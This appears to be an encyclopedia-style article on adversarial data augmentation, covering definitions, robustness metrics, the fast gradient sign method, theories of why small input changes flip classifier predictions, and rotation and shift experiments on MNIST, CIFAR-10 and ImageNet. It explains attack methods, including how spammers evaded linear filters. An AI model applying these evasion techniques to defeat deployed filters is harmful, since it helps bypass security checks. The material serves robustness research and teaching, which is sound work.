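# Adversarial data augmentation as a test of robustness: input changes that keep the right answer but flip a model's prediction

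## What an adversarial augmentation is

An adversarial augmentation is a change to an input, such as a small rotation of an image or a rewording of a sentence, that does not change the correct answer but makes a trained model give a wrong one. The term combines two older ideas. Data augmentation means training a model on altered copies of its examples so that it learns to ignore differences that do not affect the answer. An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered to make a model err, in the classic case by adding pixel noise too faint for a person to notice. Researchers use adversarial augmentations to test how much a model's good results depend on the exact form of its inputs, and some also train models on them.

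Most of this work concerns classifiers, models that assign each input to one class from a fixed list. For example, a digit classifier has to assign an image of a handwritten 6 to one of ten classes. A sentiment classifier has to mark a sentence from a film review as positive or negative. *Text Data Augmentation for Deep Learning* (Shorten, Khoshgoftaar and Furht, 2021) gives the example "The world of Atlantis, hidden beneath the earth's core, is fantastic". The label of an input is its correct answer, as competent people would give it. The image's label is "six", and the sentence's label is "positive".

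A neural classifier computes a score for each class and outputs the class with the highest score. A digit image of 28 by 28 pixels is a list of 784 numbers, or a point in a space of 784 dimensions. The decision boundary is the surface in that space where the top-scoring class changes. Modas (2022), in *Robustness and invariance properties of image classifiers*, measures an image's distance to this surface by the smallest amount of added noise that changes the prediction. Rotating the 6 moves its point along a curve, and the prediction changes wherever the curve crosses the boundary.

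Training relies on a loss, a number that grows as the model's output gets further from the label. A common choice, cross-entropy, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct class. It comes to 0.11 when the model puts 90% on "six", 0.51 at 60% and 2.30 at 10%. The loss can therefore rise well before any error appears: a rotation that pulls the probability from 90% to 60% raises it almost fivefold, and the classifier still outputs "six". Many search methods exploit this by looking for changes that increase the loss, in the hope that the prediction will eventually flip. (The fast gradient sign method, which the next section explains, does so in a single step.)

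Ordinary data augmentation chooses input changes without searching for ones that cause the model to make errors. In random augmentation, the training program picks a rotation, a shift or a word swap at random, applies it to a training example and keeps the old label. The range of these random changes matters, though. Modas points out that training on random rotations of up to 10 degrees may not make a classifier robust to larger ones.

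### The formal definition

Let f be a classifier, x an input and y its label. Let T be the transformation set, meaning all the changes that the tester allows, with their limits. A transformation t from T is an adversarial augmentation of x for f if

f(x) = y and f(t(x)) ≠ y.

The model must get the original right and the altered version wrong. The first condition excludes existing errors. If the classifier mistakes an upright 6 for a 0, the tester learns nothing about rotation when it also mistakes a rotated 6 for a 0. Whether a change is adversarial also depends on the model. A tilt of 20 degrees may be adversarial for one classifier and harmless for another that differs only in its training.

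Everything else rests on T, which has to contain only label-preserving transformations. A 6 remains a 6 when someone tilts it by 30 degrees, and it becomes a 9 at 180. Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, describe each change by three numbers, an angle θ and two shifts δu and δv. A pixel at position (u, v), counted from the centre of the image, moves to

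u′ = u cos θ − v sin θ + δu
v′ = u sin θ + v cos θ + δv.

Engstrom and colleagues limited rotations to 30 degrees either way and shifts to roughly 10% of the image's size, to keep the altered image visually similar to the original. These limits depend on human judgement about what a viewer would accept, since no formula determines them. The researchers note that a rigorous definition of visual similarity would require a formal account of human perception.

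Earlier research mostly avoided the difficulty by using norm-bounded perturbations, meaning noise whose size, measured by a mathematical norm, is at most a fixed limit epsilon. If epsilon is small enough, the two images look alike. But images can also look alike when they are far apart in pixel space. Tilting the 6 by a few degrees turns many black pixels white and many white ones black, yet a reader hardly notices the tilt. A small epsilon therefore rules out many rotated and shifted images that look harmless.

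It is harder to preserve the right answer when editing text than when editing images. Replacing "fantastic" with "wonderful" in the Atlantis sentence probably keeps the label, but deleting, inserting or swapping words at random may not. Shorten and colleagues note that all of the simple text edits in common use can change the correct answer, whereas a photograph of a cat is still a photograph of a cat after a shift or a change of colour. A later section covers experiments on whether human judges agree that a given edit keeps the label.

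### Testing without labels

Often a tester has plenty of inputs and no labels for them. A weaker test then asks only whether the prediction changes:

f(t(x)) ≠ f(x).

Engstrom and colleagues define an adversarial example this way. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018) do the same in *Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Rules for Debugging NLP models*. They look for changes that preserve a text's meaning but alter the model's prediction, then generalise them into replacement rules that work on many inputs. This definition lets a tester detect an error without knowing the right answer, because if a model gives different predictions for two sentences that mean the same, at least one prediction must be wrong.

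A model can pass this test by being consistently wrong. Wang, Webb and Rainforth (2019), in *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification*, mention the extreme case of a network that always makes the same incorrect prediction and passes perfectly. The test can also penalize a model for a correct prediction. If the classifier reads the upright 6 as a 0 but the tilted 6 correctly, the test counts a failure because the prediction changed.

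Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, sort the competing definitions by what they compare with the model's output on the altered input x′:

| Definition | The change counts as a failure if the output on x′ differs from |
|---|---|
| Prediction change | the model's output on the original x |
| Corrupted instance | the correct answer for the original x |
| Error region | the correct answer for x′ itself |

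The three definitions agree if the model was right about x and the change doesn't alter the correct answer. An adversarial augmentation meets both conditions by definition, so much of the dispute doesn't apply to it. Diochnos and colleagues prefer the error-region version in general, because only it guarantees that the model is wrong about the altered input. Wang and colleagues object that nobody can measure the error-region version, since testers usually have no labels for altered inputs, and they settle for the corrupted-instance version.

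Different definitions of an adversarial change can give very different estimates of a model's robustness. Diochnos and colleagues study a toy problem in which the inputs are strings of random bits and the correct rule answers "yes" only if every bit on a certain list is 1. Suppose the true list has 3 bits and a badly trained model has learned a list of 100 that includes those three. By their formula, changing the model's prediction takes about 50 bit flips on average, which makes the model look very robust. Yet their bound on the average number of flips needed to reach an error is only 4, because setting the three bits on the true list to 1 makes the correct answer "yes" while the model almost always still outputs "no". Strictly speaking, this is not an adversarial augmentation, since the correct answer has changed. But a tester who assumes that the correct answer stays the same and looks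 only for changed predictions would miss the error.

### Neighbouring ideas

Some edits are meant to change the label. Shorten and colleagues describe a project in which paid workers reversed the verdict of film reviews with as few changes as possible. The Atlantis sentence comes from that project. In the worker's version, the world of Atlantis "is supposed to be fantastic", which makes the review negative. Such a sentence is usually called a counterfactual example, and a classifier fails on it if its prediction stays the same. Turning the handwritten 6 upside down also changes the correct label, from 6 to 9. A model can do well on one kind of test and badly on the other. A sentiment classifier that looked only at the word "fantastic" would keep its prediction through many harmless rewordings, but it would also miss the change made by "supposed to be".

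Some augmentations blur the label on purpose. *Narrowing Class-Wise Robustness Gaps in Adversarial Training* (2025) divides augmentation techniques into label-preserving ones and label-mixing ones, which combine training images and their labels and can give the model misleading signals about what an image shows. Mixed images can be useful in training, but they make poor test cases because a prediction can't be called wrong when the right answer is a blend of labels.

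Generative adversarial networks have little in common with adversarial augmentation beyond the word "adversarial", which in their case refers to a contest between two networks. A generator turns random noise into images, and a discriminator is trained to distinguish those images from real ones. The generator is trained to produce images that pass for real, whether or not a third model, such as a digit classifier, gets them wrong. Adding these images to a training set is data augmentation, but nobody has chosen them for the errors they cause.

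Researchers occasionally combine the two ideas. In *Adversarial Learning of General Transformations for Data Augmentation*, Mounsaveng and Ben Ayed (2019) trained a network to target a classifier's weaknesses by transforming images so that they stay in their class but are harder to classify. In their experiments, the network did better than earlier generative methods and about as well as predefined transformations, which a person has to pick with some knowledge of the task.

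### Average accuracy, worst-case accuracy and attack success rate

Once a tester has fixed T, they can turn failures into a score in several ways, and the same model can look very different depending on the choice. Here, pᵢ is the probability that a transformation drawn at random from T makes the model misclassify test example i.

Average accuracy is the mean of 1 − pᵢ over the test set. It measures how often the model will be right if the changes occur by chance, as when a camera is slightly tilted. Estimating it takes little compute. Wang and colleagues found that one random draw per example is often accurate enough, because the errors of the individual estimates cancel out over a large test set.

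Worst-case accuracy is the share of test examples that the model gets right under every transformation in T. One bad angle out of a thousand is enough to lose the example. In the language of loss, the tester replaces the average over T by a maximum:

average loss = mean over examples of E[L(f(t(x)), y)], with t drawn at random from T
worst-case loss = mean over examples of max L(f(t(x)), y), with t ranging over all of T.

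The maximum discards a lot of information, and Wang and colleagues argue that this can be dangerous where nobody is attacking the system. They imagine a network that diagnoses disease from medical scans and withstands every allowed disturbance on 80% of patients' scans, but often fails under ordinary scanner noise on the other 20%. A network that is right under 95% of random disturbances overall would be better for a hospital, even if far fewer scans withstand every disturbance. The first network may well be better against a deliberate attacker, who will find and use a disturbance that causes an error.

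Attack success rate is the share of initially correct examples for which a given search finds an adversarial augmentation. Because the rate excludes examples the model already got wrong, a weak model can look robust. Suppose model A gets 900 of 1,000 images right and a search flips 300 of them, while model B gets 600 right and the search flips 60. The success rate is 33% against A and only 10% against B, but A still has 600 correct answers left and B has 540. A success rate should therefore be reported with the accuracy on unaltered inputs.

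Worst-case accuracy is also hard to measure, because nobody can try an infinite number of angles. Diochnos and colleagues stress that the formal definitions concern only whether a harmful change exists, and that finding it may be computationally infeasible. Testers instead measure accuracy under a particular search, and the result is always at least as high as the true worst-case accuracy. The simplest method, worst-of-k search, needs no access to the model's internals. The tester draws k transformations at random, runs the model on each, and keeps the one on which it does worst.

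Trying more transformations per image (a larger k) can sharply lower measured robustness, even though the model stays the same. Suppose each random transformation fools the model 5% of the time, so average accuracy is 95%. If the failures are independent, the model classifies an image correctly on all ten tries with probability 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. With fifty tries, the probability is below 8%.

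Real failures are not independent in this way. Some images are closer to the decision boundary than others, so an image that fails once is likely to fail again. If the tester draws each transformation separately, example i, which fails a single try with probability pᵢ, survives k tries with probability (1 − pᵢ)ᵏ. The expected score is the average of this probability over the test set. The calculation below uses three invented test sets, each with an average accuracy of 95%.

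| Random tries per image | Every image fails 5% of the time | One image in ten fails half the time, the rest never | One image in twenty always fails, the rest never |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| 5 | 77% | 90% | 95% |
| 10 | 60% | 90% | 95% |
| 50 | 8% | 90% | 95% |

The column with evenly spread failures shows the lowest values that a 95% average permits, because (1 − p)ᵏ is convex in p and any unevenness in p raises its mean. The 60% figure is therefore a lower bound, not a forecast.

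Engstrom and colleagues' measurements on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, are consistent with this. Their ordinary network got 94.23% right under a single random rotation and shift. If failures were independent, accuracy under worst-of-10 search would be about 55%, but they measured 73.32%. They also tried a full grid of 775 combinations, made from 5 by 5 shifts and 31 angles. Independent failures would have reduced accuracy to practically zero, yet it was 26.02%. Some digits were much more fragile than others, with about a tenth of those that the network had first classified correctly failing on at least a fifth of the grid.

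So the same network, with the same limits on rotation and shift, scores 94%, 73% or 26% depending on how thoroughly the tester searches for transformations that cause errors. A robustness figure means little unless the tester also states how many transformations the search tried and how it chose them.

### Searching for weak spots

Shorten and colleagues applied to language a view of augmentation that two of them had already set out for images, in which the adversary is in effect a search algorithm. There are far more possible augmentations than anyone could train on, and the model already handles most of them. The useful ones are those it gets wrong. Each of these exposes a weak part of the decision boundary, where it runs too close to a real example, and training on the altered input with its correct label pushes the boundary away. Shorten and colleagues describe strengthening decision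 boundaries as a general motif of data augmentation. Random augmentation has the same purpose but doesn't search for the weak parts.

They draw the contrast using "controllers", their term for algorithms that decide which augmentations to apply and how strongly. An ordinary controller looks for settings that improve the model's performance and generally tries to avoid misclassifications, while an adversarial controller looks for settings that cause them. For text, they point to TextAttack, an open-source library that splits an attack into a goal, a set of constraints, the available transformations and a search method. The first three correspond roughly to the definition above (a wrong output, the limits on T, and T itself), and the measured score depends on the search method.

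Repairing the weak spots that adversarial augmentations expose need not improve ordinary accuracy, because a search picks these inputs for their difficulty and they may be unlike anything in the test set. For example, Shorten and colleagues note that many attacks on text models consist of typing errors, which a spell checker would often remove before the model received them. *Data Augmentation via Structured Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) conjectures that training on adversarial examples wastes part of a model's capacity on difficult transformations that may never occur in natural data.

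That is a conjecture, and it applies mainly to pixel noise, which is structured only to break the classifier. It applies less to a tilted 6, since people write at a slant and cameras tilt. But high accuracy on the ordinary test set doesn't show that a model is robust to attack. *On Data Augmentation and Adversarial Risk* (2020) compared several augmentation techniques and found that some reduced classification error without a matching reduction in risk under attack. Modas likewise reports that standard augmentation fails to improve robustness to adversarial perturbations, even where it helps with particular distortions.

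## Why a small change can flip a prediction

People were fooling classifiers well before deep networks became common. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017) dates the research to 2004, when Dalvi and colleagues, soon followed by Lowd and Meek, got spam past linear filters with a few edits that left the message readable. A linear filter gives each word a weight and scores a message by adding up the weights of its words. Suppose it blocks anything that scores above 0, and an email scores 2. If the spammer misspells "winner" (weight 1.5) and adds "meeting" (weight −0.8), the score drops to −0.3 and the email gets through. To keep the edits few, attackers began with the words that had the largest weights.

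Many researchers hoped that nonlinear classifiers would be harder to fool. In 2013 Šrndić and Laskov attacked a nonlinear detector of malicious PDF files, and their most aggressive strategy worked on only 0.025% of the malicious examples. Biggio and Roli explain that this attack suited linear classifiers and was too simple for nonlinear ones. *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, by Biggio, Corona and colleagues (published in 2013, put online in 2017), presents a better attack. It uses the gradient of the classifier's score, a list of numbers giving how fast the score rises as each input rises. The attack changes the input by a small step that lowers the score, pulls it back if it has moved too far from the original, and repeats until the score stops falling. *AdversariaLib* (2016) describes a software library for such tests and shows the method turning a handwritten 3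 into an image that a linear classifier classifies as a 7.

*Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) reported the weakness in deep networks and introduced the term "adversarial examples". Ian Goodfellow, one of the co-authors, later gave the best-known explanation. According to Biggio and Roli, the group wanted to understand what networks had learned, so they searched for the smallest change to an image that would alter the network's answer. They expected changes to the background or the object's shape, but the changes were almost invisible.

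For an image x and a chosen wrong class l, their search looks for an added change r that minimises

c|r| + loss(x + r, l),

while keeping every pixel within its normal range. The first term keeps the change small and the second pushes the network towards the wrong class. The program adjusts c to find a small change that succeeds. This worked on every image they tried, in every network they studied. On MNIST, where pixels run from 0 to 1, an average change of about 0.06 per pixel was enough to bring a network's accuracy down to zero. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits hardly readable, yet about half were still classified correctly.

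Szegedy and colleagues also found that adversarial examples transfer between models. They split the MNIST training images into two halves and trained a network on each. Images altered to fool the first network fooled the second 5.9% of the time. Enlarging the changes from about 0.06 to 0.1 per pixel raised that rate to 43%, while random noise of the larger size produced an error rate of only 2.7%. Because the two networks shared no training images, at least part of the weakness can't come from quirks of one training set.

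They applied this to data augmentation. They argued that standard deformations of training images are inefficient because they are highly correlated and come from the same distribution throughout training, whatever the model has learned. They therefore kept a pool of adversarial examples and continually replaced part of it during training. A small network trained this way had a test error below 1.2%, compared with 1.6% with weight decay (a penalty on large weights) alone and about 1.3% with dropout, which switches off random units during training. The gain appeared only when they altered the outputs of each layer as well as the images.

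To explain the weakness, they tentatively suggested that adversarial inputs lie in tiny pockets, too rare to appear in a test set but close to nearly every image, much as there are rational numbers arbitrarily close to every real number. Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, illustrate this with a classifier that tells positive numbers from negative ones correctly when they are irrational and incorrectly when they are rational. A number drawn at random is practically certain to be irrational, so the classifier passes any random test, though every input has an error right beside it. Tanay and Griffin object that the analogy doesn't explain why training would produce such a strange rule.

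### The linear explanation

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, which a conference published in 2015, argued that networks needn't be strange at all. Even a linear model can have adversarial examples if it has enough inputs. Such a model computes a score w·x + b, where w is a list of weights. Adding a change η to the input changes the score by

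w·η = w₁η₁ + w₂η₂ + … + wₙηₙ.

Suppose no pixel may change by more than ε. Each term wᵢηᵢ is largest when ηᵢ has the same sign as wᵢ and size ε, so η = ε sign(w) raises the score the most. The increase is εmn, where m is the average size of a weight and n is the number of pixels. To lower the score, the attacker reverses the sign of every ηᵢ.

Suppose a model with weights of size 0.1 classifies a digit image with 784 pixels, and ε = 0.05, a twentieth of the range from white to black. The aligned change moves the score by 784 × 0.1 × 0.05 = 3.92. If the signs are random, most contributions cancel, and the standard deviation of the total is only 0.1 × 0.05 × √784 = 0.14. Both changes alter every pixel by the same amount, but the aligned one moves the score by 28 times the standard deviation of the random one. If the score was 2 and the model converts scores to probabilities with the usual logistic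 function, the aligned change lowers its confidence in the right answer from 88% to 13%. A typical random change leaves it between 87% and 89%.

A deep network is not linear, but over a short distance its loss J is approximately so:

J(x + η) ≈ J(x) + η·∇ₓJ,

where ∇ₓJ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. The gradient now takes the place of w, and the same reasoning gives

η = ε sign(∇ₓJ).

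If the gradient of the loss at four pixels is 0.3, −0.02, 0 and −1.1, and the limit ε on each pixel's change is 0.05, the fast gradient sign method adds 0.05, −0.05, 0 and −0.05. The second pixel changes as much as the fourth, even though the loss is far less sensitive to it, because the limit applies to each pixel separately. For logistic regression, a linear classifier, the result is the most damaging change within the limit. For a deep network it is an approximation, but it takes only one gradient calculation, whereas Szegedy and colleagues ran a full optimisation for every image.

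Goodfellow and colleagues hypothesised that the approximation would be good enough because designers build networks from nearly linear parts to make them easier to train. In their best-known example, the image classifier GoogLeNet labelled a photograph "panda" with 57.7% confidence. After a change of 0.007 per pixel, about the smallest step an 8-bit image can record, it labelled the image "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence.

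### What the method did to digit classifiers

On MNIST, Goodfellow and colleagues used a much larger ε of 0.25. The change is visible, but they argued that each pixel essentially records ink or no ink, and that people can still read the altered digits easily. They attacked a softmax classifier, which turns one linear score per class into probabilities, and a maxout network, whose units each output the largest of several linear functions.

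| Model | Error on altered digits | Average confidence when wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax, ordinary training | 99.9% | 79.3% |
| Maxout, ordinary training | 89.4% | 97.6% |
| Maxout, training with random changes of +0.25 or −0.25 per pixel | 86.2% | 97.3% |
| Maxout, training with random changes anywhere between −0.25 and 0.25 | 90.4% | 97.8% |
| Maxout, adversarial training | 17.9% | 81.4% |

In "Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples", Goodfellow and colleagues trained a network by giving equal weight to the loss on the original images and the loss on versions altered by the fast gradient sign method, recalculating these versions as the network changed. This adversarial training cut the error on altered digits from 89.4% to 17.9%. However, they measured the 17.9% with the same one-step attack they had used in training, so a more thorough search might well have found more errors.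 The network was also still highly confident in its remaining mistakes.

Adversarial training slightly improved accuracy on unaltered digits. Test error fell from 0.94% to 0.84%, or ten fewer errors on MNIST's 10,000 test images. A larger network had an error of 1.14% without adversarial training and averaged 0.782% over five runs with it. Goodfellow and colleagues called this the best result reported on the version of MNIST that ignores the arrangement of pixels, though it was statistically indistinguishable from an earlier result of 0.79%.

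The benefit was not simply that of keeping the weights small. For logistic regression with labels y of +1 or −1, training on the worst allowed change means minimising the average of

log(1 + exp(ε‖w‖₁ − y(w·x + b))),

where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the sizes of the weights. This resembles L1 weight decay, which adds a penalty on that sum to the loss. But here the penalty sits inside the loss and fades once the model classifies an example with a wide enough margin, while ordinary weight decay never switches off. In the maxout network, even a decay coefficient of 0.0025 left the error on the training set above 5%, although adversarial training worked well with an ε of 0.25.

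If the weakness comes from roughly linear behaviour, different models should make similar mistakes, because they all approximate much the same linear classifier. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* reports a test of this with altered digits. When a maxout network and a softmax classifier both misclassified a digit, they gave the same wrong answer 84.6% of the time. For the maxout network and a radial basis function network, which is much less linear and responds strongly only near particular points, the figure was 54.3%. Even that is far more agreement than chance would produce with ten classes, so linearity probably explains much of the overlap but not all of it.

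The same paper reports evidence against two other explanations. The first is that each network fails because of its own quirks, which averaging several networks should remove. An average of twelve maxout networks still misclassified 91.1% of the digits altered to fool it. The second is that networks fail because they never learn what real digits look like. A model trained to represent the digits themselves, as well as their classes, still had an error of 97.5% on altered digits.

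### Random noise and the nearest error

The two rows for random noise in the table may look puzzling, since the network had practised on changes just as large as the attacker's. The geometry of a flat boundary explains the result. Suppose an image lies at distance d from the boundary, and someone adds independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to each pixel. Only the part of the noise that points straight at the boundary matters, and this part also has standard deviation σ, however many pixels there are. The probability of an error is therefore

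Φ(−d/σ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.

If the classifier errs on 1% of noisy copies, the boundary is 2.33σ from the original image. A typical noise vector in 784 dimensions has length 28σ, about twelve times that distance. A small error rate under random noise therefore implies that some error lies much closer to the original image than the noisy copies do. Ford and colleagues (2019) studied this link between errors in noise and nearby adversarial examples. Real decision boundaries are curved, so the formula is only a guide, but it helps explain adversarial examples, since any classifier that sometimes fails under random noise should have them.

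A linear classifier also shows why training on noise helps so little. Randomly changing each pixel by plus or minus 0.25 moves an image toward or away from the boundary with a standard deviation of 0.25. If the classifier erred on only one noisy image in a million, its boundary would be about 4.75 × 0.25 = 1.2 away from the original image. The fast gradient sign method takes a step of length 0.25 × 28 = 7, and when the weights are of equal size, the whole step is directed at the boundary. Training can therefore make a network almost perfect on noise but leave it vulnerable to an aligned change of the same size per pixel. Goodfellow and colleagues explain that noise with zero mean has an expected effect of zero on any linear score, so in many cases it doesn't make the example harder.

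### Tilted boundaries

Tanay and Griffin argue that high dimension is not the reason linear classifiers can be fooled. They point out that a change aligned with the classifier's weights has a larger effect when there are more pixels, but the original score grows in the same proportion. They enlarged MNIST's 3s and 7s from 28 by 28 to 200 by 200 pixels, which multiplied the number of inputs by more than 50. A support vector machine (SVM), a classifier that seeks the widest possible gap between two classes, had a 2.7% error at both sizes. The change needed to fool it on 99% of the images had length 4.6 for the small images and 31 for the large ones. That is about 0.16 per pixel in both cases, so the extra dimensions had not made the classifier easier to fool.

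This objection is sound, but it applies only to the comparison between an adversarial change and the image's own score. An aligned change still has more effect than random noise of the same size, and this advantage grows from a factor of 28 to a factor of 200 when the images are enlarged. High dimension explains why a classifier can withstand random noise and still fail under an aligned change of the same size, but not why images lie close to the boundary.

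Linearity alone doesn't explain why small changes can flip a prediction. Tanay and Griffin made two classes of 100 by 100 images, each with random noise in the left half. The right half was black in one class and white in the other. A linear SVM learned to ignore the left half and give equal weight to every pixel in the right half. An attacker has to turn the right half grey to reach the decision boundary, which anyone would notice, so no subtle change will fool the classifier, even though it is linear and has 10,000 inputs.

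One explanation is that natural images vary a lot in some directions and very little in others. A boundary that separates the classes along a high-variance direction can tilt along a low-variance one with little effect on how it classifies real images. Suppose the data have variance 1 in one direction and one millionth in the other. Tilting the boundary from 9 degrees to 81 degrees changes the classification of only 0.2% of the examples, so test accuracy barely changes. But a point on the high-variance axis is now about six times closer to the boundary, so a much smaller change to the input can flip the prediction.

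Tanay and Griffin linked this tilt to overfitting, which means fitting accidents of the training set that don't recur in new data. On the 3s and 7s, they varied the SVM's regularisation, a setting that discourages it from fitting every training example exactly. The angle between its weights and the line joining the average 3 to the average 7 was about 4 degrees with strong regularisation and about 83 degrees with weak regularisation. Test error was lowest between these extremes. With weak regularisation, the classifier fitted the training set almost perfectly but did worse on new digits, and small changes that looked like random noise could fool it. Changes that fool deep networks look much the same, so they suggested that deep networks have a nonlinear version of the same tilt.

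*Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability* (2019) extends the idea by conjecturing that adversarial training removes the tilt along low-variance directions. If so, the changes that fool an adversarially trained network should look more like real differences between images. But Tanay and Griffin tested only linear classifiers, and their remedy is fragile even there. When they rescaled each pixel before training, the SVM made fewer errors on the test set (1.2%), yet its angle rose to about 86 degrees. They also admitted that they didn't know how to regularise deep networks effectively. The transfer results are another difficulty, since two networks that overfit separate sets of images have no obvious reason to fail on the same inputs.

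### Predictive but fragile features

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued against the overfitting explanation. They said networks are easy to fool because they use patterns that predict the label even in new images, but that people can't see and a tiny change can reverse.

They define a feature as any function f that turns an input into a number, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. With labels y of +1 and −1, a feature is ρ-useful if

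E[y·f(x)] ≥ ρ, for some ρ > 0,

so that on average it points towards the right class. It is γ-robustly useful if it still does so after the worst allowed change δ to each input:

E[min over δ of y·f(x + δ)] ≥ γ, for some γ > 0.

Suppose a classifier has to tell cats from dogs. The shape of the ears might have a usefulness of 0.5, which no allowed change can lower by more than 0.1. A faint texture might have a usefulness of 0.3, which an attacker can lower by 0.6. A classifier trained in the ordinary way uses both features, because both improve accuracy. An attack can reduce the usefulness of the ears only to 0.4, but it can reduce that of the texture to -0.3, which means the texture then counts toward the wrong answer.

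Ilyas and colleagues tested for such textures using CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. They altered each training photograph slightly to make an ordinary network give a chosen wrong answer, such as "cat" for a dog, and relabelled the photograph with that answer. To a person, every label in the resulting training set looks wrong. Yet a new network trained on this set reached good accuracy on ordinary, correctly labelled photographs. It can only have learned from the slight changes, so the changes that produced the answer "cat" must contain patterns that also occur in photographs of real cats.

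In one version of the experiment, the researchers relabelled the training images by a fixed rule, so that every dog was labelled a cat, every cat was labelled something else, and so on. A network could have fitted these labels by learning to answer "cat" for a visible dog, but it would then have misclassified real dogs in the test. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) takes the result as evidence that networks can learn fragile features even when the visible ones point to a different class.

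In a second experiment, Ilyas and colleagues removed the fragile features. They started from an unrelated photograph and changed its pixels until an adversarially trained network represented it internally in the same way as a chosen training image. They gave the new picture that training image's label. A network trained on these pictures was fairly robust to attack, even without adversarial training. When the researchers used an ordinary network to make the pictures instead, the network trained on them was accurate but had almost no robustness. The weakness therefore comes at least partly from the data.

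This also explains why a change that fools one network can fool others, which is called transfer. Networks trained on separate images of cats and dogs will pick up the same faint textures, so a change that reverses those textures fools them all. Modas's work on the geometry of decision boundaries offers some independent support. He found that deep classifiers strongly tend to ignore features that don't help separate the classes, which suggests that the input directions in which they are easy to fool carry some information about the label.

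The feature account and the tilting account overlap. Tanay and Griffin distinguish a tilt in the decision boundary that improves accuracy from one that only overfits. A useful but fragile feature produces the first kind, because the boundary tilts towards a faint pattern that improves accuracy. They guessed that deep networks suffer mainly from overfitting, but the relabelling experiment is strong evidence that useful patterns account for a substantial part of the weakness.

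Fragile features may not explain every flipped prediction. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions whether these features are really useful, because the datasets contain only features taken from supervised models, which are trained on labelled examples. A pattern that helps many such classifiers might be of little use for anything else. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge a different gap, citing Nakkiran, who constructed adversarial examples that don't exploit fragile features, so a new network can't learn the task from them.

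*Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* calls errors that don't come from fragile features "adversarial bugs" and describes them as blind spots of one set of weights. The distinction matters when repairing a model by training on its errors. If an error comes from a fragile feature, the repair makes the model rely less on something that helps it classify ordinary images, so accuracy may fall. Repairing a blind spot needn't reduce accuracy, but it may not help the next model, whose blind spots could be different.

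### What carries over to rotations and rewordings

The linear argument depends on choosing the sign of the change at every pixel separately. Someone who tilts a digit can't do this. One angle determines what happens to all 784 pixels, and with two shifts the tester has three numbers to choose. (Goodfellow and colleagues mention "rotating x by a small angle" towards the gradient, but they apparently mean turning the list of pixel values as a vector in 784-dimensional space, not tilting the picture.)

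A tilt is also a large change in pixel terms. If it turns 50 black pixels white and 50 white pixels black, its length is √100 = 10, about seven times the length of the aligned change in the worked example (0.05 × 28 = 1.4). But if the signs of the weights are unrelated to the tilt, its effect on the score has a standard deviation of only 0.1 × 10 = 1, about a quarter of the aligned change's effect of 3.92.

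In practice, however, a classifier's weights are related to the digit's shape. Tanay and Griffin found that the weights of a well-regularised linear classifier for 3s and 7s look roughly like the average 3 minus the average 7. Tilting a 3 moves ink off the pixels where 3s in the training set usually have it. The score therefore probably falls because the training set contained few digits at that angle, and many tiny effects don't have to add up to cause the drop.

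The gradient still gives some information. By the chain rule, the slope of the loss as the angle θ changes is

dJ/dθ = ∇ₓJ · dx/dθ,

which is a single number. But it describes only very small tilts, and over 30 degrees the loss may rise and fall several times. With three numbers to choose, a tester can simply try many combinations, as Engstrom and colleagues did. Random tries would be hopeless in the pixel-noise example, where the aligned change is 28 standard deviations from a typical random one.

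Rewording is more like the old attacks on spam filters than like pixel noise. A linear filter's score still changes by the sum of the individual effects, but a spammer who can edit only five words gets at most the five largest effects, not hundreds of small ones. To defend against this, researchers before 2010 trained filters with more even weights, so that an attacker would have to change more words.

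The edits are also discrete. A program can follow the gradient through the numbers that represent a text, but it will usually reach a point that doesn't correspond to any text. Biggio and colleagues note that a gradient search in a discrete space has to look for a permitted neighbour that lowers the score. For the review of the Atlantis film, this means trying actual replacements for "fantastic" and checking that each keeps the sentence positive. The gradient can help identify which word to replace, but not whether the new sentence means the same.

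The explanation based on fragile features is the easiest of those above to extend to other kinds of input change, because its definition allows any set of permitted changes. A feature can be robust to one set of changes and fragile under another. For example, the amount of ink in the middle column of a digit image might remain predictive under faint pixel noise but not after a shift of three pixels. The word "fantastic" predicts a positive review, and it survives a typing error elsewhere in the sentence but not replacement by "wonderful". A model that has learned to withstand pixel noise may therefore still fail on tilted digits.

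## Experiments on image classifiers

As far as Engstrom and colleagues know, Fawzi and Frossard (2015) were the first to show that small rotations and shifts can make neural networks misclassify images. For each image, Fawzi and Frossard computed the smallest transformation that changes the network's prediction, and they used its size to compare network designs and training methods. By this measure, a network that first fails at a tilt of 20 degrees is more robust than one that first fails at 8 degrees.

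In a study published in its final version in 2019, Engstrom and colleagues instead fixed the limits in advance and measured worst-case accuracy within them. They tested a small network on MNIST and two versions of ResNet, a widely used design, on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. ImageNet is a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. They allowed shifts of up to 3 pixels for MNIST and CIFAR-10 and 24 pixels for ImageNet. Where a rotation or shift left part of the frame empty, they filled it with black.

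They compared grid search over the 775 combinations of shift and angle, worst-of-10 search, and gradient search. The gradient search started from a random setting and took 200 small steps, each in the direction that raised the loss fastest.

| Accuracy of ordinary networks | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered images | 99.31% | 92.62% | 75.96% |
| One random transformation | 94.23% | 60.93% | 63.39% |
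| Gradient search | 79.84% | 62.69% | 63.12% |
| Worst-of-10 search | 73.32% | 20.13% | 47.83% |
| Grid search | 26.02% | 2.80% | 31.42% |

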